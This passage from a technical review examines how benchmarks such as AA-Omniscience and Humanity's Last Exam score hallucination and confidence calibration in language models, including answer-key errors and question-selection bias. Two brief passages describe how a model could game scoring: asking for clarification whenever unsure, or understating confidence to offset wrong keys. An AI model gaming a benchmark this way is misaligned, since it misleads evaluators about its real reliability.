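The choice of test questions is a more serious gap for reasoning models. SimpleQA mostly tests whether a model remembers an obscure fact, and OpenAI says that it measures factuality only for short questions with a single verifiable answer. In a long calculation, a model can know every relevant fact and still make a mistake at one step, and it may be able to find the mistake by checking its work. The consistency check might also behave differently on such problems, since two attempts that use the same faulty method will agree. Kalai and colleagues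 argue that the incentive to guess is the same for any kind of question, including when a model can search the web and finds nothing conclusive. They are right about the incentive, but their experiment does not show that stated penalties work equally well for mathematics or programming.

### Changing existing benchmarks or adding new ones

Kalai and colleagues want stated penalties for errors added to benchmarks that developers already use, such as SWE-bench. Separate hallucination tests have existed for years but seldom appear on the main leaderboards. A model that becomes more honest about its uncertainty may score higher on one such test but lower on many accuracy-based ones. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which one extra test can correct because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's score on other tests.

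Ravikumar agrees that the main benchmarks need reform but does not think reform is enough, partly because benchmark scores are only one influence on how a model behaves once people use it. Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks count right, wrong and abstained replies separately, and report calibration error and the Brier score next to accuracy.

Adding a stated penalty to an existing benchmark takes little work, because the questions and official answers can stay the same. But it changes the task, so new scores can't be compared with old ones unless the benchmark also keeps a version without a penalty. Faulty questions also distort scores more when errors are penalized, as the SimpleQA example shows. A benchmark whose answers are reliable enough for an accuracy ranking may need cleaning before it can support a penalty of 9. A new benchmark can plan for penalties from the start, as AA-Omniscience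 does by subtracting wrong answers from right ones.

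## AA-Omniscience, an index that subtracts wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The benchmark asks for facts that only an expert is likely to know, and its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The first version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose the domains partly for their economic weight, since together they account for 44% of US wages.

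An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. Each question needed a single short answer, such as a name, a date or a number, and had to make sense without the source. For example, the agent revised a question about the error "in the example of super.prop" to name the JavaScript operation that causes the error. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from several developers and used the results to keep the set hard, which can put those models at a disadvantage. They warn that the wording may favor GPT-5 models, because GPT-5 wrote it.

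The models get no search engine or other tools. The prompt requests only the answer and says that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but it doesn't give the size of the penalty. Under this scoring rule, a model that assigns its answer a 60% chance of being right should give it, but the model could reasonably interpret the prompt as a request to abstain. Differences between models' scores therefore partly reflect how cautiously each model interprets the instruction.

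A second language model, which was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at launch, grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the official answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did, but some of the distinctions in its instructions are hard to justify. A profit of 28.1 million is partially correct if the official answer is 28 million, but 100.2 million is correct if the official answer is 100 million. The software version "1.5" is incorrect if the official answer is "1.5.0". Because an incorrect answer loses a point, regrading it as correct adds two points instead of one.

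### The two formulas

Let $R$, $P$, $W$ and $N$ be the numbers of right, partially right, wrong and unattempted answers. The Omniscience Index is

$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{R - W}{R + P + W + N}.$$

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. Partial answers and abstentions neither add nor subtract points. In the terms of the previous section, the penalty is 1 and the correctness threshold is 50%.

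Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{P + W + N}.$$

The denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. Multiplying the rate by 1 minus the accuracy gives wrong answers as a share of all questions.

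A model's hallucination rate can be much higher than the share of all questions it answers wrongly. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a hallucination rate of 91%, yet the model came second on the index with a score of 16. It got 56% of the questions right, so the 91% applied only to the other 44%, and it answered 40% of all questions wrongly. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had almost the same accuracy, 55%, but a hallucination rate of 50%. It answered 22% of all questions wrongly and scored 33.

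A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

### The launch results at other penalties

At launch, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning had the highest accuracy, 39%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% but led the index with 4.8. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate. The wrong answers and scores below are calculated from these rounded figures, except for the wrong answers of Claude 4.1 Opus, which are calculated from its index score. Its hallucination rate comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

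| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 36 | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 39 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 39 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 16 | −6 | −50 |
| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, Grok 4 and GPT-5 share first place among the four models. With a penalty of 1, Claude 4.1 Opus leads and GPT-5 drops to last, behind a model with less than half its accuracy. With a penalty of 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku has the best score of the four, although never answering would score higher. Claude 4.1 Opus leads only for penalties between about 0.4 and 2.1.

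These figures rescore answers that the models gave under one prompt. The last column shows how a more cautious user would value the same answers. It does not predict how the models would behave under a stricter rule, because they might have abstained more often if told that an error would lose them 3 points.

The table also shows why the hallucination rate is a poor guide to whether a given answer is true. Excluding partial answers, Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on 42% of the questions it answered and GPT-5 on 44%. Haiku's hallucination rate is low because it answered far fewer questions.

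Two models can also tie on the index and still suit different users. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. These figures give both models an index of 43. Claude Fable 5.1 leads by about 2 points if wrong answers carry no penalty, but trails by about 4 if the penalty is 3.

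### The model that never answers

Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. But they note that no tested model came close to doing this. The lowest share of questions attempted by any model was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

They also suggest a smaller penalty for a later version. With a penalty of 0.5, a model that answers everything and is right half the time would score 25 instead of 0. The silent model would stay at 0, below all four models in the table. But errors would matter less, so the threshold for answering would drop to one in three, and Claude 4.1 Opus's lead over Grok 4 would shrink to about one point.

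Ranking the silent model fourth may be reasonable, because zero is what a user gets by not using a model at all. If a wrong answer harms the user as much as a right answer helps, and the user relies on every answer, then 33 of the 36 models were no more useful on these questions than having no model. The index is informative in that sense, but it is misleading as a ranking of how well models judge their own knowledge, because a model that never answers has shown no such judgement.

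### The current version

Artificial Analysis replaced the first version with v1.1 in October 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the changes. The new set has 3,000 questions and covers the same number of topics as the first. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The index is now called the Net Score, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

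The grader has changed as well. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 an index of 40 in June 2026, but the September figures for the same model work out to 43. The company switched to a new grading model in August and reported slightly higher scores across the updated evaluations (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the grader probably explains most of the difference. Three points is a large change on an index that Claude 4.1 Opus once led with 4.8.

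According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a Net Score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score on the old version in September, with 44. Most models score lower on the new questions than on the old ones, so easier questions do not explain the rise.

The two leading figures imply that Fable 5.2 answers 12% of the questions wrongly and declines or only partly answers 9%. When it gives a full answer, it is right about 87% of the time. It would score 43 at a penalty of 3, but −29 at a penalty of 9, where the threshold is 90%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Even if it got only 15% of the questions right, it would score about −16 at a penalty of 9 and overtake Fable 5.2. The current leader is therefore a poor choice for users who would be seriously harmed by errors, though it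 is the best choice for some others.

A few of the answers credited to the Fable models come from a different model, because Artificial Analysis tests them with a "fallback" that passes requests flagged as a safety risk to another model. For Claude Fable 5, the company recorded this on about 8% of tasks across all its main evaluations. These were mostly scientific questions and included some from AA-Omniscience.

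Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, an average of nine evaluations, but does not use the Net Score there. The benchmark contributes up to 15 of the index's 100 points, with up to 10 for accuracy and up to 5 for 1 minus the hallucination rate. Oddly, a model that never answers gets 5 of the 15 points, slightly more than GPT-5 would have earned with its launch figures.

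Knowing more can even lower the total. Fable 5.2's figures earn it

$$10 \times 0.79 + 5 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{12}{21}\right) = 10.04 \text{ points.}$$

Suppose it learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines, and nothing else changed. It would then earn

$$10 \times 0.80 + 5 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{12}{20}\right) = 10.00 \text{ points.}$$

If a model replaced one "I don't know" with a right answer, it would make as many errors as before, but they would be a larger share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. A score based on that share would get slightly worse, which should not happen when a model improves in this way. The Net Score would go up by one point.

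### Different leaders in different domains

No model led in every domain at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Positions also varied by domain lower in the ranking, where Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

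Jackson and colleagues conclude that users should choose a model by its results in their own field. A hospital that went by the overall index would have picked Claude 4.1 Opus, although Grok 4 did better on health questions. The overall score weights each domain by its number of questions, and few users ask questions in those proportions.

The domain results need some caution, though. Six domains share 6,000 questions, an average of 1,000 each. On 1,000 questions, the index of a model like Claude 4.1 Opus has a standard error of about 2.6 points from the choice of questions alone, and the error would be larger for a domain with half as many, so a narrow lead in one domain may be luck. Artificial Analysis colors the domain results from red for the worst model to green for the best, which shows the order of the models but not the size of the gaps or whether the best model scores above zero.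 The domains also cover less than the list suggests, because all the questions are in English and many sources come from English-speaking countries.

### Credit for asking a question back

The grader counts a reply that asks for more context as not attempted, so it earns the same 0 as "I don't know". This rarely matters in AA-Omniscience, because an agent removed or rewrote ambiguous questions. But real users often leave out something the answer depends on, and then asking for it is better than guessing or giving up.

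*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured what models do in that situation. Five open-weight models were given 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without the name it depended on. A question about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Among the questions they answered, their error rate was 39.1% for the complete versions and 52.0% for the incomplete ones. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or the assumption behind the answer.

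Sadi and colleagues argue that benchmarks should record requests for clarification as a separate outcome and give credit for them. In their own grading, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both had scored for correctness, but both had marked many clarifying questions as errors. A later check, with help from an AI model, reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. The corrected figures still combine requests for clarification with refusals.

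The study's results allow a rough estimate of how much a clarifying question is worth. On the complete questions, the models were right 59.9% of the time and wrong 38.5% of the time, for a score of 21 at a penalty of 1. On the incomplete ones, they scored −3. When a model asks "Which chief?", the user can complete the question by sending one more message with the name. "I don't know" doesn't prompt the user for the missing detail, so scoring both replies as 0 undervalues asking for clarification. The estimate assumes that the questions on which models asked for clarification were about as hard as the others.

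If a benchmark gave credit for every clarifying question, a model could cheat by asking for more context whenever it didn't know the answer. A benchmark can prevent this by mixing complete and incomplete versions of its test questions, as Sadi and colleagues did, and rewarding requests for context only when information is missing.

### What the index cannot measure without a confidence

Jackson and colleagues describe AA-Omniscience as a measure of "knowledge calibration", but the benchmark does not collect probabilities from models, so nobody can compute an ECE or an AUROC from its results.

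The results give one point on the accuracy-coverage curve, at whatever level of caution the model inferred from the prompt. They also don't show whether the model declined the right questions. The index is the same whether the model would have answered 60% of the declined questions correctly, which would make it too cautious, or 5%, which would mean it chose well. Telling these cases apart would require the model's best guess on every question, including those it would otherwise decline, and its confidence in each guess.

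## Humanity's Last Exam, where models state a confidence with each answer

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) records a confidence with every answer, which AA-Omniscience does not. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of them are mathematics. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

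Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error next to each model's accuracy, which few popular benchmarks do. But its makers selected questions that models had failed, and some of its official answers are wrong. Both problems can make a model look more overconfident than it is.

### From stated confidence to calibration error

The prompt tells the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, in that order. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answer with the official one and extracts the confidence. Both prompts appear in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026), the Nature version of the exam's paper. If a reply contains no confidence, o3-mini must record 100%. A reply that breaks off before the final answer therefore counts as wrong with 100% confidence, so a reasoning model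 that often reaches its output limit would look overconfident even if the confidences it did state were well calibrated.

The exam uses a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. With the same symbols as in the formula for ECE, it is

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} \, (a_g - \bar{c}_g)^2}$$

Unlike ECE, this formula squares the gaps before averaging them, then takes the square root of the average. Large gaps therefore count for more, and the result is never below the ECE for the same groups. The invented Model C, for example, has an ECE of 37% and an RMS error of 46%.

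The official code also groups answers differently from ECE, which often uses confidence bands of equal width. The code sorts the answers by confidence and cuts them into groups of about 100. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists its settings as p = 2, for the squaring, and β = 100, for the group size. In a group of 100 answers that each have an even chance of being right, accuracy typically differs from 50% by about 5 points by chance. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore have an error of up to about 5%, so small differences between models mean little.

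### Results since the launch

The first seven rows below come from the Nature paper. The last two come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, with their model names taken from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows whether the exam's makers used the model to select questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Used to select questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | yes |
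| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% | yes |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | yes |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | no |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | no |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | no |

GPT-4o was almost always wrong, so its calibration error of 89% means its confidence averaged roughly 80 to 90%. Phan and colleagues conclude that models fail to recognize questions they can't answer.

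The most accurate model on Scale's leaderboard now scores 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, but that model could use tools, so the two results are not directly comparable. Scale ranks models by accuracy alone, but still gives a calibration error for 53 of its 55 entries. One of the two entries without a calibration error is Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is new to the leaderboard.

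Calibration error has generally fallen since the benchmark launched, partly because accuracy has risen. But models with similar accuracy can have very different calibration errors. The second-place model on Scale's leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy and a calibration error of 51%. The first is a much better choice for a user who takes stated confidence at face value.

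Neither score measures separation. Scale could publish an AUROC with little extra work, because it already has a confidence and a grade for each answer.

### Selecting questions that models failed

Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also had to test text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question passed only if every model tested got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question passed if no more than one got it right. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed and went on to human reviewers.

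The filter keeps the exam difficult, but it undermines the calibration scores of the models used for filtering. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If an examiner keeps only the 200 it got wrong, its accuracy on them is 0% and it looks 80 points overconfident. The examiner created that gap by choosing questions after seeing the results. Dawid's test of calibration on subsets rules out this kind of selection, because it requires choosing each day in a subset before that day's outcome is known.

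The launch figures for the first four models in the table are therefore poor evidence of how well calibrated they were in general. A model that is right on 85% of the answers it gives at 85% confidence could produce similar figures if tested only on questions it had already failed. The models did get a few questions right on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues attribute this to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on another run. They warn against reading much into small changes in accuracy near zero.

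For a newer model, the bias depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the older ones. Suppose a newer model also gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right and states 80% confidence in each answer, and the examiner keeps the 200 questions that the older model failed. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the newer one gets 160 of the 200 right and looks calibrated. If it fails 100 of them, its accuracy is 50% and it looks 30 points overconfident. If it fails all 200, it looks 80 points overconfident. In this example, the bias is 80 points multiplied by the correlation between the two models' errors.

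Newer models probably share some of the older ones' errors, since they learn from much of the same text. Several models also had to answer each HLE question incorrectly, which makes the questions harder than if only one model had to fail. The bias from this selection should shrink as models improve and make different mistakes, but nobody can work out its size from HLE's scores alone.

The results of the two models with about 46.5% accuracy suggest that the bias is not the main reason for the largest errors. Their calibration errors differ by 31 points, although both answered the same questions and neither was used to filter them. Filtering could explain that difference only if one model shared far more of the older models' mistakes than the other. It is more likely that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview really is more overconfident.

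HLE's makers also keep a private set of questions to check whether models have memorized the public ones. The private set can't be used to detect the selection bias, because its questions had to pass the same kind of test.

### How wrong answer keys distort calibration

The filter also lets through questions with a wrong answer key. A model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and passes. A small error rate among submissions can therefore become a large one in the exam. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong key and all of them passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers.

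Human review did not reliably remove these errors. Phan and colleagues say they did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full because many questions were so specialized. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver that gives 99% confidence to every answer scores 90% and looks nine points overconfident. If a share $k$ of the keys is wrong and the errors are spread evenly, a calibrated model's answers at confidence $c$ are marked right only $c(1-k)$ of the time. The false gap is $ck$, so when $k$ is 10%, it is 9 points at 90% confidence and 3 points at 30%. Wrong keys therefore matter more as models become more accurate and justifiably more confident.

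They also create a bad incentive. The perfect solver could reduce its calibration error to zero by claiming 90% confidence instead of 99%. Its Brier score would also improve, because a proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence in whatever the benchmark checks, which here is whether the answer matches the key.

Wrong answer keys distort separation less than calibration. With 10% of the keys wrong, the invented Model B's AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.77, while its ECE rises from 0 to 6%. Wrong keys also make abstention harder to judge. Ravikumar points out that a model may decline a question because the question is ambiguous or its key is wrong, but accuracy scores alone don't distinguish this from ignorance.

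### Audits of the answers, and the makers' reply

The makers audited the exam twice before its release, each time on a sample of 200 questions. Students from leading American universities solved the questions in full, and then organizers, authors and auditors discussed apparent errors until they agreed. After the first round, the makers removed or revised questions with faults similar to those the audit had found. They estimated from the second round that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

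In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab that builds AI agents for science, published a less favorable audit. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the lab checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-search agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to how the makers selected questions.

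Phan and colleagues responded by doing their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18%. When they counted a question as faulty if any expert objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argue that a single reviewer can miss a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

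These are fair reasons to use several reviewers and hear the author's defense. But a question that experts can't settle without its author is a poor basis for calling a model overconfident. Phan and colleagues describe 15.4% as in line with other well-known benchmarks, which is generous. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues (2025) that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, less than half HLE's rate. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because an expert who disagrees with the answer key may be mistaken. MMLU's error rate also varies by subject and is 57% in virology, so a benchmark that reports calibration by domain needs an error rate for each domain.

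### What changed when researchers repaired the questions

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba audited all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 (in some cases only to correct the answer's explanation), and marked the other 689 as uncertain. They also tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. Below, "repaired questions" are those where they changed the question or the official answer.

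| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, repaired questions | Calibration error, repaired questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45% → 36% | 14% → 52% | 63% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40% → 32% | 20% → 50% | 59% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56% → 49% | 19% → 49% | 74% → 45% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 73% → 63% | 8% → 43% | 83% → 47% |

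For these four models, the accuracy gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the repaired ones. This implies that Zhai and colleagues changed the question or answer for about a quarter of the text-only set. The repairs reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error by 9 points, a fifth of the total. Faulty questions therefore explain a substantial part of the overconfidence on the exam, but not most of it.

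After the repairs, the models did better on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole. The filter could explain this, because an easy question with a wrong key would pass as a hard one. The repair process could also have tilted the new keys toward answers that models tend to give, because Zhai and colleagues used model answers to look for faults and suggest corrections, although experts made the final decisions. If so, the errors may have affected calibration less than the table suggests.

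According to Scale Labs, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated edition of the exam, on September 17, 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The Center also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If "easy" means that current models answer them correctly, this repeats the original selection with newer models and will bias their calibration scores in the same way.

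HLE-Diamond is a smaller, revised set that Artificial Analysis describes as 1,000 refined and updated questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Of these, 272 include an image. The company now labels the original exam "legacy" and uses HLE-Diamond for 10% of its Intelligence Index. It reports accuracy on a single run of HLE-Diamond, but no calibration error. Better answer keys should make calibration scores more trustworthy, so they are still worth publishing. Even with perfect keys, the questions carried over from the original exam would still be ones that older models failed.

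### Remedies and their costs

An unfiltered control set would show how much of a model's apparent overconfidence comes from selecting questions that models had failed. The examiner could draw the set at random from all submissions and report calibration on it separately. The drawback is that experts would have to check questions that are easy for most models. A model that gets 95% of 500 control questions right also makes only 25 errors, too few to estimate its AUROC precisely.

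The examiner could instead keep the hard questions and correct for the selection. In the example with 1,000 questions, the examiner would keep all 200 questions the model got wrong, add 200 chosen at random from the 800 it got right, and count each added question four times. The weighted accuracy would be 80% again, matching the model's confidence. The examiner could also test newer models on the same weighted set, because it represents the original 1,000 questions. But this works only if the examiner saves the questions that models answered correctly and also checks their answer keys. The weights also make the results more sensitive to chance.

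Auditing the answer keys takes more expert time. Zhai and colleagues used two independent teams and a final round of expert decisions, and still could not settle 28% of the questions. For most of the physics, engineering and humanities questions that failed their first check, they could not decide whether the problem itself was sound. Dropping the unsettled questions would therefore narrow the range of domains the exam covers.

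An audit would take less work if it started with questions on which several models confidently give the same answer and the answer key gives a different one. Checking only those questions would favor the models, because it would never find an error in the key that matches a common model mistake, so the examiner also needs to check a random sample.

That sample gives an error rate to publish with the scores. If 15.4% of HLE's answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85%. A much higher score would suggest that a model had memorized the keys or made the same mistakes. With a penalty of 9 points per error, the perfect solver would score −0.54, worse than a model that never answers.

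However, measuring an error rate near 15% to within 2 points would take about 1,250 questions, half the exam. Sampling 200 questions from each of HLE's eight subject categories would take 1,600, if every category had that many, and would still leave a margin of about 5 points in each category.

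## Studies that disagree on whether reasoning improves calibration

Reasoning before answering might expose a model's mistakes and lower its confidence, or it might raise its confidence in a wrong answer. Two research teams tested this in 2025 and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that reasoning models are better calibrated than similar models that don't reason at length, while the other found that reasoning models are overconfident and become more so as they reason longer. Both teams used stated confidence but made different comparisons. Both also relied partly on expected calibration error (ECE), which changes with accuracy even when a model's confidence stays the same.

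### Reasoning models against their counterparts

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Three of the six were compared with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the other three belong to the GLM-4, EXAONE 3.5 and Qwen3 families. The Qwen3 comparison isolates the effect of reasoning especially well because the user can switch the model's reasoning on or off.

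Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, so reasoning at length hardly changes accuracy on them. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two difficult multiple-choice exams. The models were prompted to reason step by step, assess their confidence, and then choose one of ten labelled classes, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

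The table shows one of the pairs, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek made the second by training a Qwen2.5 model on reasoning traces from its R1 model. Each cell gives the non-reasoning model's result first.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.176 → 0.157 |
| NonambigQA | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 | 0.303 → 0.241 |
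| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 49% → 59% | 0.230 → 0.115 | 0.621 → 0.677 | 0.295 → 0.218 |
| SuperGPQA, other | 33% → 40% | 0.431 → 0.245 | 0.522 → 0.537 | 0.416 → 0.305 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 67% → 79% | 0.094 → 0.105 | 0.806 → 0.842 | 0.170 → 0.121 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | 56% → 65% | 0.230 → 0.039 | 0.636 → 0.654 | 0.283 → 0.213 |

Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in 36 settings, each pairing one reasoning model with one dataset. They report that the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of them. In the three exceptions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. The count leaves out ECE on the multiple-choice datasets, which would add a fourth exception, R1-Distill on MMLU-Pro mathematics.

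The main results also likely contain a copying error, because the figures for Qwen3 with reasoning match those for QwQ, another of the six models, to the last digit on all six datasets. The error probably doesn't change the conclusion for Qwen3. In a variant of the experiment with separate Qwen3 figures, switching reasoning on cut ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079.

For the pair in the table, the evidence of improvement is stronger for calibration than for separation. When Yoon and colleagues drew new samples of questions, AUROC on TriviaQA varied by about 0.02, more than the gain of 0.013. They had also made each model always choose its most likely next word, although developers often recommend some randomness for reasoning models. With the recommended randomness, R1-Distill kept its lower ECE on both factual datasets, but its AUROC fell just below Qwen2.5's. Some other pairs show a much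 larger gain in separation. On TriviaQA, for example, AUROC rose from 0.675 for GLM-4 to 0.777 for its reasoning version.

### Which parts of the chain matter

To find out when confidence estimates improve, Yoon and colleagues stopped the models at eleven points in their chains of thought, from start to end, and asked for an answer and a confidence estimate each time. They used the factual datasets, where accuracy stays fairly stable when a chain ends early. The reasoning models' confidence estimates generally improved steadily along the chain. The other models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no chain of thought.

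They then edited R1-Distill's reasoning chains and gave them back to the model, which stated a new answer and confidence. Removing the whole chain lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, but the other edits hardly changed it.

| Chain given to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
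| Without reflection on its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Of the three edits, removing alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration the most. Yoon and colleagues conclude that this "slow thinking" produces the better calibration. But the edit left only the steps that support the final answer, so the model was given a one-sided argument, and high confidence is a natural response to that. The result shows that the model's confidence depends on the doubts in its chain, but it is weaker evidence about models that never explore alternatives.

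In another test, Yoon and colleagues gave three non-reasoning models three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning and asked them to reason in the same way. ECE, AUROC and the Brier score improved for all three models on both factual datasets. GLM-4 improved the most, and its ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126.

Removing the hedges worsened ECE but improved AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model then using almost only two confidence levels on TriviaQA, 95% and 65%. But using fewer levels doesn't in itself raise AUROC, since a tie counts as half a correct ranking. The hedges seem to have brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy while making it slightly worse at ranking its answers.

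### Four reasoning models without counterparts

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Their five datasets were ARC-Challenge (school-level science), five subjects from MMLU, StrategyQA (questions with unstated intermediate steps), GPQA and SimpleQA. They used four prompts and found that the choice made little difference on average. They measured ECE and the maximum calibration error, but not AUROC or the Brier score.

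All four models scored above 90% on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where their calibration errors were low. Accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower on StrategyQA and GPQA, and below 40% on SimpleQA. On these three datasets, the models were overconfident, usually stating confidence above 85%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated overall.

Mei and colleagues did not run any non-reasoning models. Their only comparison is with a published ECE for an early version of GPT-4 on part of MMLU. They print this figure as 0.7 and say it is lower than all their own results. They presumably mean 0.7%, since an ECE of 0.7 would indicate very poor calibration. A single figure from another experiment can't show that reasoning training makes models overconfident.

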